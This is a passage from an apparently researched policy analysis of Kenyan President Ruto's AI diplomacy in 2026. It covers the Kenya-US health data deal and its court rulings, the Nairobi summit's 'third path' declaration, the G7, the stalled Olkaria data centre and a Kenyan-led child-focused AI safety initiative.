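Common rules protect people only as well as the weakest regulator enforces them, and South Sudan was still planning a data protection law in April 2026. Kenya would probably host a large share of the servers, and Ruto promotes it as "the gateway to Africa", so Ugandans might see little improvement in depending on Nairobi instead of California. The market would be fair to Kenya's neighbours only if it gave their regulators real power over Kenyan companies. Ruto asks for harmonised rules, but he has not said whether he would accept giving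 neighbouring regulators that power.

### The health agreement with the United States

Kenya's own conduct has provided a test of Ruto's statements. On 4 December 2025, it signed a Health Cooperation Framework with the United States, covering HIV, tuberculosis, malaria, maternal health and disease outbreaks. The agreement is worth $1.6 billion over five years, and Kenya agreed to raise its own health spending by 109 billion shillings (Kamau, *Kenya-US Health Cooperation Deal Worth Ksh 207 Billion Now Takes Effect*, 2026). A separate Data Sharing Agreement accompanied the framework, and the health ministry had put both texts on its website by January 2026 (JURIST, *Kenya's Health Data Deal With the US*, 2026).

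The Consumers Federation of Kenya went to court within a week of the signing. It argued that Kenya would lose control over how others used the data once it left the country, according to Mwakilishi's *Court Suspends Kenya–US Health Agreement over Data Privacy Concerns* (2025). It also demanded that officials' decisions based on Kenyan health data be public, auditable and jointly supervised, as Creamer Media's *Kenyan court suspends health pact with US to hear data privacy case* (2025) reports.

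The High Court first suspended the data-sharing provisions. On 19 December it halted the whole framework in response to a separate petition from Senator Okiya Omtatah, as JURIST's *Kenya dispatch* explains. The Court of Appeal temporarily lifted the High Court's orders on 13 May 2026, according to CGTN (2026), and in June the Treasury confirmed that the agreement was in force. In October the appeal judges set aside the December order while the dispute continued. They feared that patients who depended on the programme could suffer irreversible harm, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

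On 8 December 2026, High Court judge Patricia Nyaundi declared the agreement void with immediate effect. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports her finding that the process behind it breached Article 10 of the constitution, which lists national values such as public participation and transparency. A ruling on those grounds concerns how the government made the agreement, not whether the data terms were safe. The government could appeal, or consult the public and sign a similar agreement.

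The government has argued that the agreement never threatened anyone's privacy. According to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2025), health minister Aden Duale said that it upheld Kenya's sovereignty and data protection laws and denied that it exposed personal medical information to foreigners. Ruto also tried to reassure Kenyans that their data would be safe. According to The Rio Times' *US Envoy Defends Kenya Health Data Deal* (2026), the US envoy, Carla Benini, said that the patient data were anonymised. The government could also point to practical benefits, including better disease surveillance and laboratories, and a plan to move more than 13,000 US-supported health workers onto the public payroll.

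Anonymisation is a reasonable answer to the complaint about privacy if it is done well, although someone with other records can sometimes identify a patient. It does not address the complaint about control. A foreign laboratory could use anonymised Kenyan records to develop a drug or train a diagnostic model, and Kenya might have no say and no share of the profit.

The agreement is fairly consistent with Ruto's own statements, since he has promised to protect data and has welcomed partners who help to collect them. It is harder to reconcile with statements by his deputy and his envoy. Kindiki warned against data dependency on 2 June 2026, six days before the Treasury's announcement. But he added that donors should support systems that the country owns, and American money spent on such systems might meet his standard.

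Kenya was also negotiating from a weak position, with patients' treatment at stake. TRT World's *Digital sovereignty* reports that Zimbabwe turned down $367 million under the same American initiative, citing sovereignty, and that Zambia refused to sign a package worth more than $1 billion. Washington then reportedly considered withholding HIV drugs from Zambia. At least 14 African countries accepted the funding. Governments that bargain one at a time are easy to pressure, and a common African position on health data would have helped all of them. As the African Union's reform champion, Ruto was unusually well placed to propose one.

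## The 2026 summits with France and the G7, and the demand for compute

Ruto and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, co-chaired the Africa Forward Summit in Nairobi on 11 and 12 May 2026. Twenty-four presidents attended the opening, according to the Kenyan presidency's *President Ruto Calls for Mutually Beneficial Relations Between Africa and France*. The summit was the first of its kind that France had held with an English-speaking country, according to the French foreign ministry's *Africa Forward* (2026), and some of its conclusions were meant to feed into the G7 summit that France would host in June. Nairobi was therefore a good place for Ruto to start if he wanted to put an African request about AI to the richest governments.

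In his opening statement, Ruto mentioned AI twice, both times in connection with young people. He hoped that training them would lead to "AI-driven transformation", and he wanted them to "lead the next frontier of artificial intelligence and digital innovation". He said they needed access to education, digital infrastructure, affordable capital, markets and opportunity to do this. He did not specify what kind of digital infrastructure he meant, such as data centres or phone masts.

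A United Nations transcript of the session confirms that he delivered both remarks. Speech-recognition software produced the transcript, which is full of errors ("artificial intelligence" appears as "future intelligence"), but it follows the prepared text closely and contains nothing else about AI.

Macron said more about technological dependence. In the same transcript, which uses an interpreter's English translation of his French, he said that Europe was seeking strategic autonomy "so as not to depend on American or Chinese power", and that Africa had the same goal.

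### The third path

That idea is the basis of the AI section of the Nairobi Declaration, which the leaders adopted on 12 May. They called their approach a "third path", which Techweez (2026) explains as being tied to neither the American nor the Chinese technology industry, with Africans owning more of their own data and AI systems. TechCabal's *AI is now a geopolitical asset* (2026) reports that 30 heads of state signed the declaration.

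The leaders called for investment across "the full digital and AI stack", from broadband cables to finished AI models. They wanted regional data centres and cloud computing that runs on clean energy. They also promised to support African language models, local datasets and open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Open-weight models may be the most practical part of the plan. A Kenyan hospital could run one on its own server without sending patients' scans abroad, and the developer could not later switch it off.

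The commitments are loose. In a passage quoted in People Daily's *Forward Summit declaration* (2026), the leaders "recognise" that taking part in the AI age "requires investment", which describes a need but obliges no one to meet it. None of the passages on AI that People Daily, TechCabal and Techweez quote includes a sum, a deadline or a named payer, so a government that signed and then spent nothing on compute would be hard to accuse of breaking its word. Officials may still find the text useful to cite when they apply for a development loan or choose between cloud suppliers.

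At the summit, Macron announced €23 billion of investment for the private sector in Africa, with €14 billion from French companies and €9 billion from African ones. Kenya's presidency printed the amounts in pounds. Neither he nor the presidency said how much of this was for AI, so it would be wrong to treat the €23 billion as a budget for the third path.

It is also unclear how independent the path would be. New data centres in Africa would still need advanced chips, most of which American companies design. Working with France could help by spreading Africa's dependence among more suppliers, but French companies want customers too. Macron replied that Europe gains when Africa becomes more autonomous. That is plausible for minerals and energy, where both want alternatives to China, but less obvious for cloud services, which European companies would prefer to keep selling to Africans.

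### "To write the rules together"

Kenya had already attended three G7 summits since 2017, according to Chatham House's *Kenya's G7 role must address the economic pressures fuelling domestic criticism* (2026). Its invitation to the Évian summit drew more attention because France had reportedly left out South Africa under American pressure. If that is true, Ruto's invitation also shows how little control African governments have over who speaks for them at the G7.

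Ruto was most ambitious when he told reporters on 16 June that "Africa is going to write the rules" and would not be "merely a consumer" of AI, according to *Ruto confident Africa's voice will shape G7 outcomes* (Kipkemoi, 2026). *Engage Africa as a trade partner, not a hurdle* (Njaaga, 2026) quotes a more modest version, in which Africa wants "to write the rules together" with others. The second version is a request that the G7 could grant. Neither version includes a rule that Ruto wants to change or a body that he wants to join.

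The accounts of what Ruto said in the summit's session on AI are paraphrases from his own office. According to a presidential statement in Capital FM's *President Ruto Pushes G7 Leaders to Back Africa Through Investment Guarantees*, he said that African countries and communities must help shape global technology governance. The press service's account, published as Citizen Digital's *President Ruto pushes for new global financial order at G7 Summit* (2026), does not include this. In that account, he spoke about digital inclusion and child safety, and asked for age verification, parental controls and better protection from AI-generated abuse. An earlier article, *Ruto heads to France for G7 summit to push for Africa investment* (Ndungu, 2026), appeared under a headline that included "AI equity reforms", but neither account describes such reforms.

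Kenya and the other four partner countries joined the G7 in a declaration on protecting children online (Adhiambo, 2026). In the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the leaders call for age checks and easy-to-use parental controls, much as Ruto did. His spokesman said that Kenya had influenced eight of the summit's documents. The similar wording is weak evidence for that, because the leaders were also welcoming principles that G7 ministers had already adopted. Ruto's more distinctive point was that the protections should work in Swahili and in Sheng, the Nairobi slang that mixes Swahili with English. A filter built mainly for English could easily miss a threat in Sheng.

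The heads of AI companies also sought influence at Évian, where the G7 leaders held a formal session with them. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) describes this as only the second time that a G7 summit had included business leaders in this way. The executives know far more about the technology than most governments do, and their companies would have to follow the rules.

### Altman and Rubio

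Ruto planned to meet OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic to seek jobs and investment in digital infrastructure, according to The Standard's *Ruto heads to France as Kenya pushes Africa's agenda at G7*. Ndege (2026) reports in *What Ruto's meeting with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman tells us* that on 17 June Ruto announced he had met Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

In a post quoted by Nairobi Leo, Ruto wrote that they had "explored potential collaboration", including making Nairobi the home of the first OpenAI Academy in Eastern Africa, which would teach AI skills. He did not mention computing capacity, prices for Kenyan users or the handling of Kenyan data. An academy could help many people and would probably also bring OpenAI customers, but it is a strange first project for the third path, which Ruto had endorsed five weeks earlier.

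In September, Ruto discussed AI with Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, during the UN General Assembly in New York. According to Ruto's account in allAfrica's *Ruto, Rubio Discuss Trade, Ai and Regional Security During New York Talks* (2026), they discussed its use in health, education and finance, and exchanged views on governing it responsibly. They also talked about critical minerals and nuclear energy. The article mentions no agreement on these subjects. The United States had voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI seven months earlier, and there is no sign that Ruto asked Rubio to reconsider.

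### Clean power, minerals and young workers

In public, Ruto has mostly asked for things that support computing capacity rather than for the capacity itself. In Nairobi he asked for access to digital infrastructure, and at home he has asked for more power stations. At the G7 he said that Africa has many of the minerals needed for AI, according to People Daily, and Njaaga quotes his appeal to "process our minerals in Africa". In these speeches he did not ask for chips, a reserved share of anyone's computing time or a lower price. The Nairobi Declaration, a joint text, does call for compute capacity.

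Ruto's speeches contain the parts of an argument: Africa has clean energy, minerals and a young workforce, all of which the AI industry needs, so companies should build data centres and factories there, and Africans should share in the profits.

This argument addresses a real shortage. Africa has 0.6% of the world's data centre capacity, according to Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026), and only 5% of African businesses say they have the affordable AI they need. The first figure covers all data centres, including those that handle email and bank records. Africa's share of the specialised chips used for AI is probably even smaller.

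Clean power is the strongest part of the case, especially in Kenya. Data centres run day and night, and geothermal plants, which use heat from underground, can supply them steadily, while solar panels need storage to do so. But Ruto spoke in Nairobi of Africa's renewable energy "potential", which can't power data centres until the plants are built. Guterres told the same summit that 600 million Africans have no electricity (the transcript has "billion"). A large data centre might take power that homes need, but it might also help them, because a big customer with a long contract makes a new power station easier to finance.

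Clean power may not decide where companies build data centres. Semafor's *Energy shortfall 'problem' scuppers Kenya's $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Microsoft announced another $329 million for cloud services in South Africa, where most electricity comes from coal. Microsoft already had data centres there.

Companies have little reason to build data centres near mines, because ore may pass through refineries and factories in several countries before it becomes part of a chip, and the finished chip is light and easy to ship. But governments can use minerals as bargaining power. They could make access to a mine conditional on local refining, or even on a supply of computing time. This would work best if the main producers acted together, and Kenya is not the most important of them.

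For young workers, a data centre offers many jobs during construction but relatively few afterwards. The better jobs are in writing software and adapting models, which engineers can do far from the servers. Nairobi's experience with such jobs is discouraging. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Microsoft's Nairobi Africa Development Centre Reportedly Closing Its Engineering Operations* that Microsoft told staff on 12 October 2026 that it was closing the engineering operations at its Africa Development Centre in the city.

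Even if a company does build in Kenya, it doesn't automatically follow that Africans would gain. A start-up in Eldoret might want to train a model to recognise crop diseases, using chips that a foreign cloud company rents out from a nearby data centre. If the start-up has to pay the same dollar price as a bank in London, the location saves it no money. If demand is high, customers with long contracts may get the chips first. The start-up would get faster connections, and Kenyan courts would have more power over the servers, but neither would make training affordable.

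The government could change this by bargaining before construction. In return for land and electricity, it could require the owner to reserve, say, 5% of the chips for Kenyan universities and small companies at a reduced price. Ruto has not publicly proposed such a condition.

People can also get access to compute without a data centre nearby. UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026) quotes Italy's ambassador as saying that the forum had distributed 1.5 million GPU hours with Cineca, an Italian supercomputing centre, as well as credits from Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft. A GPU is the type of chip most often used for AI. That equals about 170 chips running for a year, which is plenty for adapting existing models to African languages but far too little for training a leading one. Donors can stop giving, but for a researcher who needs chips this month, donated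 compute is more useful than a plan for a data centre.

### The data centre at Olkaria

Kenya has already tried to attract a very large data centre. In May 2024, during Ruto's state visit to Washington, Microsoft and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, announced a $1 billion project at Olkaria, in the Rift Valley. Global Voices' *From blooms to bytes* (2026) places the site beside geothermal fields, in a 342-hectare industrial park owned by KenGen, Kenya's main electricity producer. G42 was to lead construction of the centre, which would host Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, for customers in East Africa. According to Tom's Hardware, the first phase was to use 100 megawatts (MW) and open by 2026, with a long-term goal of 1,000 MW.

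On 29 April 2026, Ruto gave a meeting of local leaders at State House his explanation of what went wrong. *Why Kenya must raise power output to 10,000MW* (Wanjala, 2026) quotes him at length. He recalled that "we clapped" at the news of the billion dollars. Back in Kenya, he hurried officials through the paperwork, then learned that the data centre needed 1,000 MW and the country had 3,000. Turning it on, he said, "would have meant switching off half of Kenya".

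By Ruto's own figures, the data centre would have needed a third of Kenya's electricity capacity. Citizen Digital's *Kenya's $1B Microsoft data centre project in limbo over power concerns* quotes him as saying that capacity was 2,300 MW, which would make the share 43%. Khusoko cites the energy regulator's figure of 3,199.9 MW for December 2023.

Khusoko points out that Ruto was describing the project at its full eventual size. The first phase would have used about 3% of Kenya's capacity. Even that might have been hard to supply in the evening. Citizen Digital reports that peak demand passed 3,000 MW in 2025, and that Ruto admitted to daily power cuts between 5 pm and 10 pm. Kenya's power shortage is serious, but it doesn't fully explain why a 100 MW project failed to start.

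Money explains more of the delay. The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Microsoft wanted Kenyan public bodies to guarantee they would buy a fixed amount of computing capacity every year. The government would not commit to as much as Microsoft asked. Anonymous officials told Semafor that the Treasury had declined to approve the project's funding, and that by August 2025 both sides knew the data centre would miss its opening date.

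The guarantee could have given Kenyans a real share of the computing power, which the government could have used or passed on to universities. But taxpayers would have risked paying for servers that nobody needed. Without knowing the price and quantity, it is hard to say whether the Treasury was right to refuse. Either way, Kenya would have had to pay for access, even with the data centre on its own land.

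Ruto also had a political reason to talk about electricity capacity. Semafor notes that he faces an election in 2027 and used the project to defend an unpopular plan to raise $38 billion for energy and other infrastructure, partly by selling state assets. He wants 10,000 MW of capacity, by 2030 according to Semafor, although in Rome eight days before the State House meeting he had set a seven-year timeline for more than tripling the supply.

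The project is stalled, but nobody has formally cancelled it. After Ruto's remarks, John Tanui, the principal secretary for ICT, said that it had "not failed or withdrawn" and that its scale needed more work, according to PC Gamer. In September, *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) still described it as Microsoft's most stalled African project. Microsoft's choice of Nganga, whose background is in government relations, may mean that it wants to keep negotiating.

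Smaller data centres look more achievable, and some experts prefer them, according to allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026). In September 2025 Nxtra, part of the phone company Airtel Africa, began building a 44 MW centre at Tatu City, near Nairobi, for completion in 2026. A Greek company, Amaco Energy Group, has proposed a $1.5 billion AI data centre in Mombasa that would not use the national grid, according to Whitehead's *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa* (2026). That would avoid the power cuts, but after Olkaria, Kenyans have good reason to be cautious about the proposal until construction begins.

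### An African initiative on AI safety

On 17 September 2026, Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reported that Kenya was preparing an international declaration on AI safety, with Australia and the United Kingdom among the countries involved. Thigo said the subject had gained momentum after Ruto and Macron held a session on it during the Nairobi summit. Their talks covered child safety in particular.

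The initiative is at an early stage. Its stated purpose is to advance cooperation on AI safety, especially to protect children, but the report mentions no budget, staff or plan to test AI models. Kenya has already joined broader international statements on AI safety, so another would be most useful if it led to practical work, such as shared tests of how chatbots respond to children in African languages.

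Ruto has said little about AI safety. In Dubai in 2024 he warned in general terms about reckless experiments with unsafe technology, and at the G7 he asked for protections for children. He has not discussed the dangers that worry many AI researchers, such as systems that escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon. His narrower focus on protecting children has some advantages, because parents understand it, the harm is already happening, and Kenyan officials can check whether a company has fixed the problem.

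To check a user's age, a platform may ask for an identity document or a face scan. If Kenya requires foreign platforms to check ages, they could end up holding sensitive records on millions of Kenyan children. The G7 declaration calls for age checks that preserve privacy, and Kenya would need to decide what that means before making the checks compulsory.
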